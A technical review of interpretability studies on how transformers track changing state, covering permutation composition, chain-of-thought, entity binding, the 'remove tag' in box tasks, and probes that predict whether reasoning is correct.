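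The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs. In the example, shuffles 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end. Shuffles 3 and 4 together swap the first two objects, whatever order the objects are in when shuffle 3 begins, so the network can work out both pairs at the same time. In the next round it combines the two results. Moving the first object to the end turns ABC into BCA, and swapping the first two turns BCA into CBA, which agrees with the table.

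Grouping works because composition is associative: (a then b) then (c then d) gives the same result as applying a, b, c and d one by one. Each round doubles the number of shuffles a result covers. Six rounds cover 64 shuffles and seven cover 128, so 100 shuffles need seven rounds.

In a transformer, this happens at every token position. After round k, the result at position t is

the result at position t − 2ᵏ⁻¹ after round k − 1, followed by the result at position t after round k − 1.

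At position 100, the first round covers shuffles 99 and 100, the second covers 97 to 100, the sixth covers 37 to 100, and the seventh covers all 100. Until the seventh round, the hidden state at that position contains a change that would apply to any order of the objects, rather than a particular order.

The parity-associative algorithm, which Li's team had not seen proposed before, adds a shortcut. A permutation's parity is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. Shuffles 1, 2 and 3 in the example are single swaps, so they are odd. Moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so shuffle 4 is even. To find the parity of the result, a network only has to count the odd shuffles. There are three, so the result must be odd, and CBA is indeed one swap away from ABC. The order of the shuffles doesn't affect this count, which a network can do in a few layers. Parity rules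 out half the possible orders. The algorithm then finds the remaining information by grouping shuffles, as the associative algorithm does.

### What each algorithm would look like from outside

Li and colleagues used a version of activation patching to tell the algorithms apart. They took a sequence of shuffles and changed only the first one, which changes the final order. They ran the model on the changed sequence, but at one layer they restored the original hidden states for the first few positions. They measured how many positions they had to restore before the model gave the original answer.

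At the input, restoring the first position is enough, because nothing else has changed. Deeper in the network, information about the first shuffle has spread to later positions, so a longer stretch of positions has to be restored. How quickly this stretch grows depends on the algorithm. Under the associative algorithm, after three rounds of grouping, the first shuffle is in a group that ends no later than the eighth position.

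Li's team also trained linear probes to read the order of the objects, or only its parity, from the hidden state at each position. The table below gives the expected patterns.

| Algorithm | Stretch that must be restored | Positions where a probe can read the order | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer per layer | A fixed number more per layer | Improves with the order, or stays flat |
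| Parallel | Short at first, then suddenly the whole sequence | All of them after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as long per layer | Twice as many per layer | Improves with the order, or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Twice as long per layer if the two answers have the same parity; if not, the whole sequence once parity is computed | Twice as many per layer | Perfect after a few layers |

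The parity probe may stay flat even where the order is readable, because a linear probe can miss the parity.

### Two mechanisms

The experiments used two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles of three objects and another million for five objects, and trained the models on 90% of them. The models had to give the order after every shuffle. Most of the detailed analysis concerns Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and had already been trained on ordinary text.

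Some models showed the pattern of the associative algorithm and others that of the parity-associative one, with three objects as well as five. Training runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes produced different mechanisms. For every model, patching and probing indicated the same algorithm.

No model matched the sequential pattern, which is not surprising for sequences of 100 shuffles, since a 12-layer model applying one shuffle per layer could apply only about a dozen. The absence of the parallel pattern on three objects is more informative, because a constant-depth solution exists for that case and the models did not learn it. At most, they used a constant-depth method for parity.

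In models of the parity-associative type, patching can produce an answer that is right except for its parity. This happens when the original and changed sequences have answers of opposite parity and researchers restore a long enough stretch in the middle layers. The model then combines the parity of the changed sequence with the other information about the original order, which is strong evidence that it computes the two separately. Probing also suggests this. With three objects, a probe at around the second layer assigns a probability of about one third to the correct order, as expected if it can detect the parity but cannot distinguish the three orders that share it.

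The attention heads also fit this account. In the early layers of parity-associative models, some heads attend almost exclusively to odd shuffles. Li's team measured how consistently a head prefers odd shuffles over even ones as the sequence grows. On three objects, the top head scored 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative one. In associative models, the strongest attention links form a rough tree, with later layers connecting positions further apart.

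When parity-associative models track three objects, their hidden states also have a simple geometry. When the researchers plotted the states near the last layer along suitable directions, the six possible orders lay at the corners of a triangular prism. The three even orders form one triangular face and the three odd orders form the other, so each edge between the faces joins an even order to an odd one. In one possible arrangement, swapping objects 1 and 2 turns the order at one end of each such edge into the order at the other end. The pairing varies from model to model.

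With five objects, the two parities still separate, but the 120 orders overlap in the plot. They form four clusters according to the position of the first object, and two of its five possible positions share a cluster. It is therefore unclear how these models combine the information other than parity. The researchers suspect that the models' method is brittle and may rely partly on memorisation.

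This may be why associative models tend to do better on long sequences. Both types are almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to that of the training sequences, and then get much worse. In associative models, accuracy on the order and on its parity drops below 98% at the same length, while parity-associative models start getting the order wrong when they still get the parity right. If each round of grouping takes one layer, a lack of layers doesn't explain the drop, since 12 rounds could cover 4,096 shuffles.

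Li and colleagues stress that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for the algorithms. A model that uses the associative algorithm must show the associative pattern, but a messier process that spreads information at the same rate could also produce it. The experiments are therefore better at ruling algorithms out than at confirming them. The parity result is the most specific of the positive findings because several kinds of evidence support it, including an intervention with an unusual predicted effect.

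### What decides which mechanism a model learns

During training, associative models improve on parity and order together, while parity-associative models first learn to predict the parity over the full 100 shuffles and only then learn the order. Li's team could therefore identify a model's type early. For the comparisons below, they classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full patching and probing. They placed a few models in neither group.

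Model size made little difference to which type a model became. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two types, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to become associative if they had been pretrained and parity-associative if they had not.

The researchers could also push a model towards one mechanism by training it on another task first. Models first trained to predict only whether the final order was odd or even went on to learn the parity-associative mechanism, even Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Untrained models always became associative if they first learned to predict the next word in meaningless documents, where the shuffles served as words and some words tended to occur together, as they do in texts on the same topic. Neither predicting completely random words nor starting with short sequences and moving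 on to longer ones had this effect. Of five GPT-2 models trained on progressively longer sequences, two became associative and three parity-associative.

It is not clear why word statistics should favour grouping. But two models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can compute the answer differently because of what they learned earlier, so it can be misleading to speak of "the" algorithm that transformers use for a task.

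### Writing down the state

So far, the model has had to produce each order directly from the shuffles. If it can write the intermediate orders as it goes, it needs only the last order it wrote, such as "BCA", and the next shuffle to write the next order, "ACB". Each step takes a fixed amount of computation, and the text serves as memory. A longer sequence then requires more tokens, but not more layers.

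*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this on A5, the set of 60 even rearrangements of five objects, which is also NC1-complete. A one-layer transformer failed as the sequences got longer when it had no written steps, but with them it learned the task at every length tested, up to 100 shuffles. The team trained a separate model for each length, so the result doesn't show that one model can continue indefinitely.

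A 12-layer GPT-2 model learned to write the steps for sequences of 2 to 20 shuffles. Patching showed that its feed-forward layers do most of the computation at each step. The first feed-forward layer encodes the next shuffle in the list. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the text, where the last written state is, and the late feed-forward layers combine the shuffle with that state. The final feed-forward layer alone accounts for an average of 72% of the increase in the correct next state's score.

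With 60 possible shuffles and 60 states, there are 3,600 combinations, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given next state. For each neuron in the late layers, Zhang and colleagues found the 60 combinations to which it contributed most and checked whether they led to the same state. They assigned 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, although they required only a modest match. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the neurons. The layer seems to work like a lookup table whose entries are spread over many imperfectly matched neurons.

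The paper interprets this as a finite state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to fixed rules. In such a machine, two histories that lead to the same state should produce the same internal activity, and histories that lead to different states should produce different activity. The researchers compared the sets of active units for pairs of prompts and got an average score of 0.991 out of 1. If every pair counts equally, only about one pair in 60 leads to the same state, so the average mostly measures how well the model keeps different states apart and is weaker evidence that it represents the same state consistently. An appendix also reports that the units active for a given state can vary from one step to the next.

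#### When the written state is wrong

If the text is the model's memory, an error in the text should cause errors in later states. To test this, Zhang's team replaced written states with false ones. Changing any state except the most recent one made almost no difference, because the model no longer needed it. When the most recent state was false, the model predicted the correct next state only 1.7% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the 60 possible states. Applying the right shuffle to the wrong order always gives a wrong order, so even a model that follows the rules perfectly would fail this test. The failure therefore doesn't show that the mechanism broke down.

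Training on examples with this kind of error raised the accuracy to 89.6%. To predict a state, the model has to compute it just before it appears in the text, so the hidden state at the preceding position already contains the correct state. Replacing the written token doesn't change this copy, and the retrained model reads it in its last layer. When the researchers blocked attention to the preceding position, a probe's accuracy on the correct next state fell from above 90% to nearly zero. Blocking it changed little in the model without this training, even though that model also held the correct state there.

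After training on examples with missing steps, the model could also hold more than one step in its hidden states. Probes could read the next state and the two after it at a single position. Suppressing the next state also removed the one after it. The model apparently computed the skipped states one after another in consecutive layers, much as the sequential algorithm would.

Written steps did not make the model reliable beyond its training length. The model trained on up to 20 shuffles got 99% of sequences entirely right at that length, 53% at 23 shuffles, 9% at 25 and none at 30. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors at any of these lengths. The transformer had enough layers for each step, so the theoretical limit on depth does not explain its failures. It may fail to track its position in the list of shuffles, but Zhang's team did not establish the cause.

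### Do ordinary language models also compute as they write?

A model trained only on shuffles has to write the state in its steps because its training examples do. A general language model could instead solve the problem while reading it, then write steps it didn't use to find the answer. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

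Their problems are small sets of equations, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model needs to store an intermediate result, though this is not strictly state tracking because nothing changes over time. Three worked examples showed the model how to write the solution by restating an equation, solving it, and substituting the result into the next one. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and token position to read the values of A and B, which are always single digits.

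Before the solution began, the best probe recovered the final answer, A, in 18 to 26% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 10% for uniform guessing among ten digits. For B, which takes only one addition, accuracy was 29 to 67%. Once the models were writing the solution, probes recovered both values with over 90% accuracy, typically a few tokens before the values appeared in the text. The models had therefore started on the first addition while processing the problem, but had not solved it.

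In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read B from the problem statement in about half of the cases. But when Kudo and colleagues patched the equation for B in the problem statement, replacing its hidden states with those from a different problem, the value that the model later wrote for B hardly ever changed. It did change when they patched the restated equation in the solution. The final answer also depended on the latter part of the written solution, and much less on the original problem. In models outside the Qwen family, the problem statement had a weak influence on B.

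The information is clearly present but mostly unused. However, the solution format repeats every equation just before solving it, which encourages the models to rely on recent text. The paper concludes from these results that the written reasoning is faithful. This holds for the link between the written steps and the final answer, on problems the models could not solve in advance. The researchers did not test whether the written steps were determined before the model began writing, and they note that the situation may differ for questions that need no written steps.

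Some evidence comes from reasoning models, which write much longer chains. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studies gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. Both models solve about 95% of the puzzles when they reason at length, and they often check their own work as they go. Final solutions became more accurate when the researchers corrected a faulty check and less accurate when they corrupted a sound one, so these models use what they write.

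### Which changes are hard to track?

Shuffles are an extreme case because every one of them can affect the final result. Many changes in ordinary text simply replace an old value with a new one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, which correspond to operations in a computer program:

1. A variable gets a value once and keeps it (x = 4).
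2. A variable can get a new value that replaces the old one (x = 4, later x = 2).
3. The new value depends on the old one (x = x + 5, starting again from zero after some maximum).
4. Variables can take each other's values, as in a swap (x = y).

At the second level, the model can look for the last assignment to a variable and ignore the rest. At the third, it has to take account of every addition, which it can do by counting. Shuffles of three objects also belong to the third level, while the fourth includes shuffles of five. If TC0 and NC1 differ, an idealised transformer with enough numerical precision can solve problems up to the third level but no higher. Transformers seem to learn less than this in practice, and theorists expect that even on some second-level problems they cannot generalise to longer inputs.

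The researchers built a benchmark, StateBench, with problems at all four levels. They measured the share of steps at which altering a variable's value could change the final result. In the typical problem, this share was 8% at the first two levels and about 75% at the other two.

They then trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. The models learned the first two levels well at these lengths, but even the better variant failed beyond about ten times the training length. At the fourth level, the transformers did not master even the lengths they had trained on. Li and colleagues had more success with 100 shuffles of five objects. Much of the difference may be because their models received the correct order after every shuffle, whereas the StateBench models saw only the final state. Recurrent models called Gated DeltaNets, whose updates are less restricted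 than those of earlier state-space models, learned all four levels and extended the first three to sequences of 64,000 assignments.

Four commercial models from September 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. We can't tell the cause from these scores. The limit on depth could explain a failure at the fourth level when a model answers directly, but it doesn't apply in the same way when the model writes down each state. A model that writes down each state can still fail by making a single mistake. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

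The wording of the problem also matters. The researchers presented each sequence in six ways, including as program code, as spreadsheet instructions, as people moving between rooms and as "magic numbers" hidden in an essay. Among open models trained on ordinary text, small ones solved nearly all first-level problems about magic numbers but did little better than chance when the same sequence of assignments appeared as a spreadsheet. Even models with 7 billion parameters handled longer sequences better as magic numbers than as spreadsheet instructions. What these models learned about tracking state from ordinary text did not carry over fully from one description of a problem to another.

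## Objects in boxes: how pretrained models answer questions about a changing situation

The transformers that composed shuffles had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of that one task. A general language model has had no such training, but it has read stories, recipes and computer programs that describe changing situations. Researchers test how well it keeps track of such changes by giving it short texts about objects in boxes. If the apple is in Box 1, and someone puts a watch in and takes the apple out, the model should answer that Box 1 contains the watch.

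The model has to bind the apple to Box 1, and not to another box, before it can handle any change. Most early work on binding used texts where nothing moves.

### Labels that tie words together

A model can store the location of the Eiffel Tower in its parameters because that fact was in its training data, but when an apple's location is given only in the prompt, the model has to represent it in its hidden states. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for this kind of representation using texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one label, which they call a binding ID, gives Bob and Thailand another, and answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's label.

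In the simplest version, the label is a vector added to the vector for the word:

hidden state at "France" = vector for France + first label,

hidden state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + second label.

Subtracting the first state from the second and averaging over many texts with different countries leaves only the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the labels without changing the countries. When Feng and Steinhardt did this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels of the two people had the same effect.

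Exchanging both pairs of labels brought accuracy back to at least 97%. This is the most convincing result, because a second exchange would be unlikely to repair hidden states that the first had merely damaged. Accuracy also stayed at 97% or higher when random vectors replaced the label difference.

The labels follow the order in which the pairs appear, but the model's answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the positional information so that the two people seemed to have swapped places. They found these labels, called binding IDs, in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and labels taken from one task worked in others. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism. With Stuart Russell, they later used binding to extract whole facts from a model in order to monitor it.

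### From the question back to the apple

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the attention heads that retrieve the object in a given box. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of them correctly, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

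Using path patching, they found 72 heads in four groups:

1. Structure readers, at the first mention of the box, collect information about its clause.
2. Position detectors, at the box's letter in the question, look back to the first mention and pick up the object's place in the list.
3. Position transmitters carry this place to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word to the output.

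When the team replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still reached 66% accuracy with these 72 heads, but it got almost nothing right with random sets of 72. The role of the structure readers is the least certain because the team inferred it only from where those heads attend.

To find out what the middle two groups of heads pass on, Prakash's team patched in their activations from a prompt with a different list and a question about its third box. The model then usually output the third object in the original prompt's list, not the object from the other prompt. These heads therefore transmit a position in the list, and only the value fetchers convert it into a word.

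Versions of the model with further training on arithmetic got 82% of the prompts right, although the task involves no arithmetic. In these models, the same 72 heads on their own got 72 to 73% right. When the researchers copied the value fetchers' outputs from an arithmetic-trained model into the original Llama, the original did as well as the trained one. The extra training had improved a mechanism that the original model already had.

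#### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a later study of how models track the beliefs of characters in a story, describes this kind of retrieval more generally. It calls the mechanism a lookback and borrows its terms from computing. The model stores one copy of a label, the address, next to information it may need later, the payload. It places a second copy of the label, the pointer, at the later token where it needs the information. An attention head there makes its query from the pointer, finds the matching address, and copies the payload. The researchers suggest that models learn this because they have to process the story before the question appears.

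In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In a second story, Carla goes first and uses tea. The team ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on both and patched the hidden state at the last token from the second story into the first. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the hidden state contained the word itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patched state must have carried something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first.

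When a story stated that one character could see what the other did, a further lookback between layers 24 and 31 brought in information about the observed character. It is unclear exactly what this lookback retrieves. All these experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The stories had only two characters, so a label only had to distinguish "first" from "second".

### Longer lists and a mixture of methods

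If the model finds an object by its place in the list, it needs to represent that place precisely. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 items and found that the models often represented an item's place imprecisely.

They designed prompts that separate three possible methods. The original list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the hidden state at the last token from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The answer then depends on what that state contains:

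| Mechanism | Content of the patched state | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second place in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 items, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers there matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but were close to the position the positional mechanism indicated, which suggests that its signal is imprecise in the middle of the list. The other two mechanisms are more precise and help to select the right item.

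The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" A transformer passes information only from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", and a head that searched for "tea" would not find it there. An earlier step therefore has to produce a pointer to "Tim" itself. As expected, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its clause, and on the lexical mechanism when it came last.

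A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh's team changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which is not in the original list. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", since the original list had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Patching one layer later made the model answer "cod", because by then the state contained the word itself.

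The researchers also combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of each item:

logit of item i = bell curve around the indicated place + bonus if i is the lexical answer + bonus if i is the reflexive answer.

They fitted the weights and the width of the curve to Gemma's behaviour after patching. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A purely positional rule that put all the probability on one exact place scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.5). Using position alone but spreading the probability over nearby places in a bell curve scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so a good part of the improvement comes from the spreading.

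The positional signal weakened further when there was filler text between the items. After 10,000 tokens of filler, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Following a chain of variables

The questions so far could be answered with one lookup. In a computer program, a variable may refer to another variable, as in "k = 2, j = k, w = j". To find the value of w, a model has to go from w to j, then to k, then to 2.

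In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs of this kind. The chains had up to four steps, and the programs also contained other chains as distractions. The trained model got over 99.9% of new programs right.

During training, the model first learned only that the answer is a digit, which gave 12% accuracy. It then learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised accuracy to 56%, because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the chain.

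To see how, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and patched in hidden states from the changed program. When the answer came after the second line, the number moved from assignment to assignment in successive layers and then to the end of the prompt. The third head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, so the model reused some of its parts. But in four-step chains, the researchers could not use patching to trace the number past the second assignment.

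The model also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the model moved the number straight to the end of the input in layer 1. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it only when necessary. A transformer can therefore learn to follow a sequence of assignments layer by layer, at least if it is trained on nothing else.

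### Put, remove and move

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pretrained models do something similar when objects change places. It uses a task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster devised in 2023. Each text first lists the contents of seven boxes. In one example, the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the clock and the jar are in Box 2. Up to 12 operations follow, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple.

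Tang and colleagues tested four hypotheses. The first two concern when the model works out the contents of the boxes, and the other two concern how it does so once it knows which box matters:

- **H1:** The model updates all the boxes as it processes the text, so the final hidden state contains the whole situation.
- **H2:** It gathers information about one box only, after the question has named that box.
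- **H3:** It applies the changes to that box one after another, in successive layers.
- **H4:** It combines the changes in parallel.

#### One box or all of them?

Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, a model further trained on program code. To test H1, the team trained a probe for each of 100 possible objects to predict from the last token which box, if any, held the object. To test H2, they trained probes to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the question. A text mentions only a few of the 100 objects, so a probe could score well by calling everything absent. To prevent this, the researchers scored the probes only on the objects mentioned.

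On these, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3, while the probes for the queried box reached about 0.9. Other probes accurately detected whether the text had mentioned an object. The final hidden state therefore encodes the contents of the queried box and which objects the text mentioned, but has no readable record of what is in all seven boxes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The contrast is smaller than the two numbers make it look. A probe for all boxes chooses among eight options and would get about 0.12 by guessing, whereas a probe for one box chooses between two. Most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so even a probe that always answers "no" gets a high score. The probes for the queried box found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there.

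Even if H1 fails at the last token, it could still be partly true, because the model might store each box's contents where the text last mentions that box. The team also probed the last layer there. In CodeLlama, probes at the box numbers in the operations found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. This supports H2, although a linear probe can miss information stored in another form.

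#### One change after another?

When several operations affect the queried box, it has several earlier states. Under H3, probes should read the oldest state in the earliest layers, then the next, and finally the current contents. Under H4, the parallel case, probes should read all the states best at about the same depth, because the earlier states resemble the final one, but should read the older ones less accurately. Tang and colleagues found the H4 pattern in both CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B. Nothing suggested that these models apply the operations in order, as Wu's small transformer does with assignments, or that they group them, as some of the shuffling models do.

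Both models were poor at the task in this format. CodeLlama listed the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 2 to 29% of cases, depending on how many operations affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26 to 56% of cases, in a test that included empty boxes. With two worked examples in the prompt, the larger model reached 57 to 91%, but the team ran its probes without such examples. The findings on earlier states come from prompts that the models answered correctly, so they describe how models that are weak at the task succeed. A model that tracks objects reliably may work differently.

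### The remove tag

CodeLlama handles "put" with a sequence of four groups of heads, similar to the sequence in Llama-7B. The heads that bind the watch to Box 1 are largely different from those that bind the objects in the opening description, but both sets pass on positions in the same form. When a box contained one original object and one added later, the model usually named one or the other, not both. The first object it named was correct 91% of the time, but its full list was correct only 19% of the time. This fits better with the model doing separate lookups than with it keeping a single updated list.

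Removal needs a different mechanism, because the model has to avoid naming an object that is still in the text. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a "remove" operation. Adding the operation raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's logit less, so that object fell in the ranking. The removed object also fell when the operation concerned a box that the question did not ask about, which would not be expected if the mechanism were specific to the box in the question.

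The team then looked for a signal that marks an object as removed. They trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes worked well at both "jar" and "2", in layers 5 to 10. The researchers then erased the signal at one word at a time by subtracting the directions that the probes read. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer often made the model name the jar again, and the other objects stayed in its answer. Erasing it at "2" did not bring the jar back, so the model does not use the information there to leave the jar out of its answer, even though a probe can detect it.

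The signal, which the researchers call the remove tag, is therefore attached to the object. At the word "jar", the model has not yet read which box the operation names, and the tag seems to record only that the jar is gone. It suppresses the jar in every box. This gives the right answer in the original task because each object exists only once, so removing it from the world is the same as removing it from its box. An ordinary accuracy test therefore cannot reveal the shortcut.

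The tag doesn't seem to be specific to CodeLlama. Removing an object from an irrelevant box also lowered the object's rank in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested, including some not trained on code.

Moving an object seems to combine the "remove" and "put" operations. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple gets a remove tag and Box 1 gets a signal that the apple is there. Since the tag should also suppress the apple in Box 1, the signal must outweigh it. It is not known how the signal does this or how the tag reaches the final answer. The team looked for heads that pass the tag on as a position, as happens with "put", but did not find them.

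### Three failures the tag predicts

If removal applies everywhere, a model should make mistakes that the original task never provokes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations that could provoke them. The table shows how often the two models wrongly left out the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the tag brought it back.

| Situation | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Brought back, 13B | Brought back, 70B |
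|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The situation with two pills is the fairest test because the instruction contains no mistake to correct, and the 13B model still left out the remaining pill more than half the time. In the first situation, the instruction makes no sense, and a person might also assume that the writer meant Box 3.

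Erasing the tag at one word, in one layer, restored the missing pill to the answer in about three quarters of the failures in both models. This is better evidence that the tag causes the failures than the failure rates alone, because CodeLlama often leaves out objects anyway. The researchers report the best layer for each situation, which slightly overstates how well the method works.

#### The peach that comes back

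The 13B model is hardest to repair when an object is removed from a box and later put back. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model has to put the two operations in order, since the peach is in the box only if the addition came last. A system that updates the contents after every operation gets this right automatically, because the later change overwrites the earlier one. A model that collects the removal and the addition in parallel also needs information about which came last, and erasing the tag does not provide it.

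That can't be the whole explanation. Once the tag is gone, only the addition should remain, and the order should no longer matter. In the researchers' example, Box 0 already contains an apple, so the model has to name both an original object and an added one. CodeLlama rarely manages this even when nothing has left any box. Some of the failures may come from this weakness rather than from the tag.

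The 70B model left out the returning peach in only 1% of cases. It must have some way of letting the later operation override the earlier one, even though it often failed the other two tests. We can conclude almost nothing from its 50% repair rate, which is based on only about three cases (1% of 300 prompts).

### Is there a model of the world inside?

Much of the interest in this question comes from experiments on models trained on board games. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which a move can flip many of the opponent's discs. They could use probes to recover the state of the board from the model's hidden states, although the model had only processed moves, and altering the represented board changed the moves it predicted. Adam Karvonen reported similar results in 2024 for a model trained on chess games. Many people took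 these experiments as evidence that language models build a model of the world that text describes.

Tang and colleagues' results show that one cannot assume a general model tracks the situation in a story the way the Othello and chess models track the board, though they do not refute the findings about those game models. Each game model trained on only one game and had to predict a move at every turn that depends on much of the board, so keeping the board up to date helped with almost every prediction. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on the whole situation, such as the contents of all seven boxes. Tang's team cites a proposal that pretraining does little to make models learn information that the current task does not need.

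The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the contrast with Li, Guo and Andreas's shuffling models comes from the wording of the operations. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the object, whereas "Swap the first two objects" requires a model to know the current order to tell which objects have moved. If the text names the objects, a model can search for them at the end and may not need to track each state. Training could also explain the difference, since the shuffling models had to give the correct order after every shuffle.

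The box task is less sequential than it looks because every operation names its object. The last operation that mentions the apple determines where the apple is, so a model could answer correctly by searching for that operation, without reconstructing the history. This resembles the second level of the StateBench hierarchy, where a new value replaces the old one. Working in parallel is therefore a reasonable strategy, and the 13B model fails because its remove tag does not account for which box the object left or what happened to the object afterwards. An instruction such as "Move everything in Box 2 to Box 5" would be a harder test, because the model would have to work out what Box 2 contained at that moment.

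## Predicting from hidden states whether a chain of reasoning is correct

In the box task, researchers could trace some wrong answers to one mechanism, the remove tag. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model makes mistakes in a page of algebra. Researchers can still check whether hidden states differ between correct and incorrect solutions, and train a probe to tell them apart. Such a probe could flag a doubtful answer without access to the correct one.

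It is harder to tell whether the probe detects a mistake in the reasoning or only a difficult problem, which the model is likely to get wrong whatever reasoning it writes.

### Checking the answers along the way

Reasoning models often write down an answer, check it and then try another approach, so one chain of thought can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of these answers is correct.

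The researchers split each chain into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained an expression such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The researchers then merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. For example, suppose the correct answer is 15. If the model first answers 12, then writes "wait" and answers 15, then confirms 15, the chain supplies three examples, labelled wrong, right and right.

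The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk, by which point the answer is already in the text. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear probe often did just as well.

The tests covered six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), 0.84 on competition problems (MATH), 0.80 on the harder AIME competition and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The AUROC exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test set contained only 104 answers to 25 problems.

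Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probes were calibrated. When a calibrated probe gives answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are right. The AUROC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities, compare each group's average prediction with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps. The average gap was 3 percentage points for the 8B model on MATH, and ranged from 1 to 14 points across all models and datasets.

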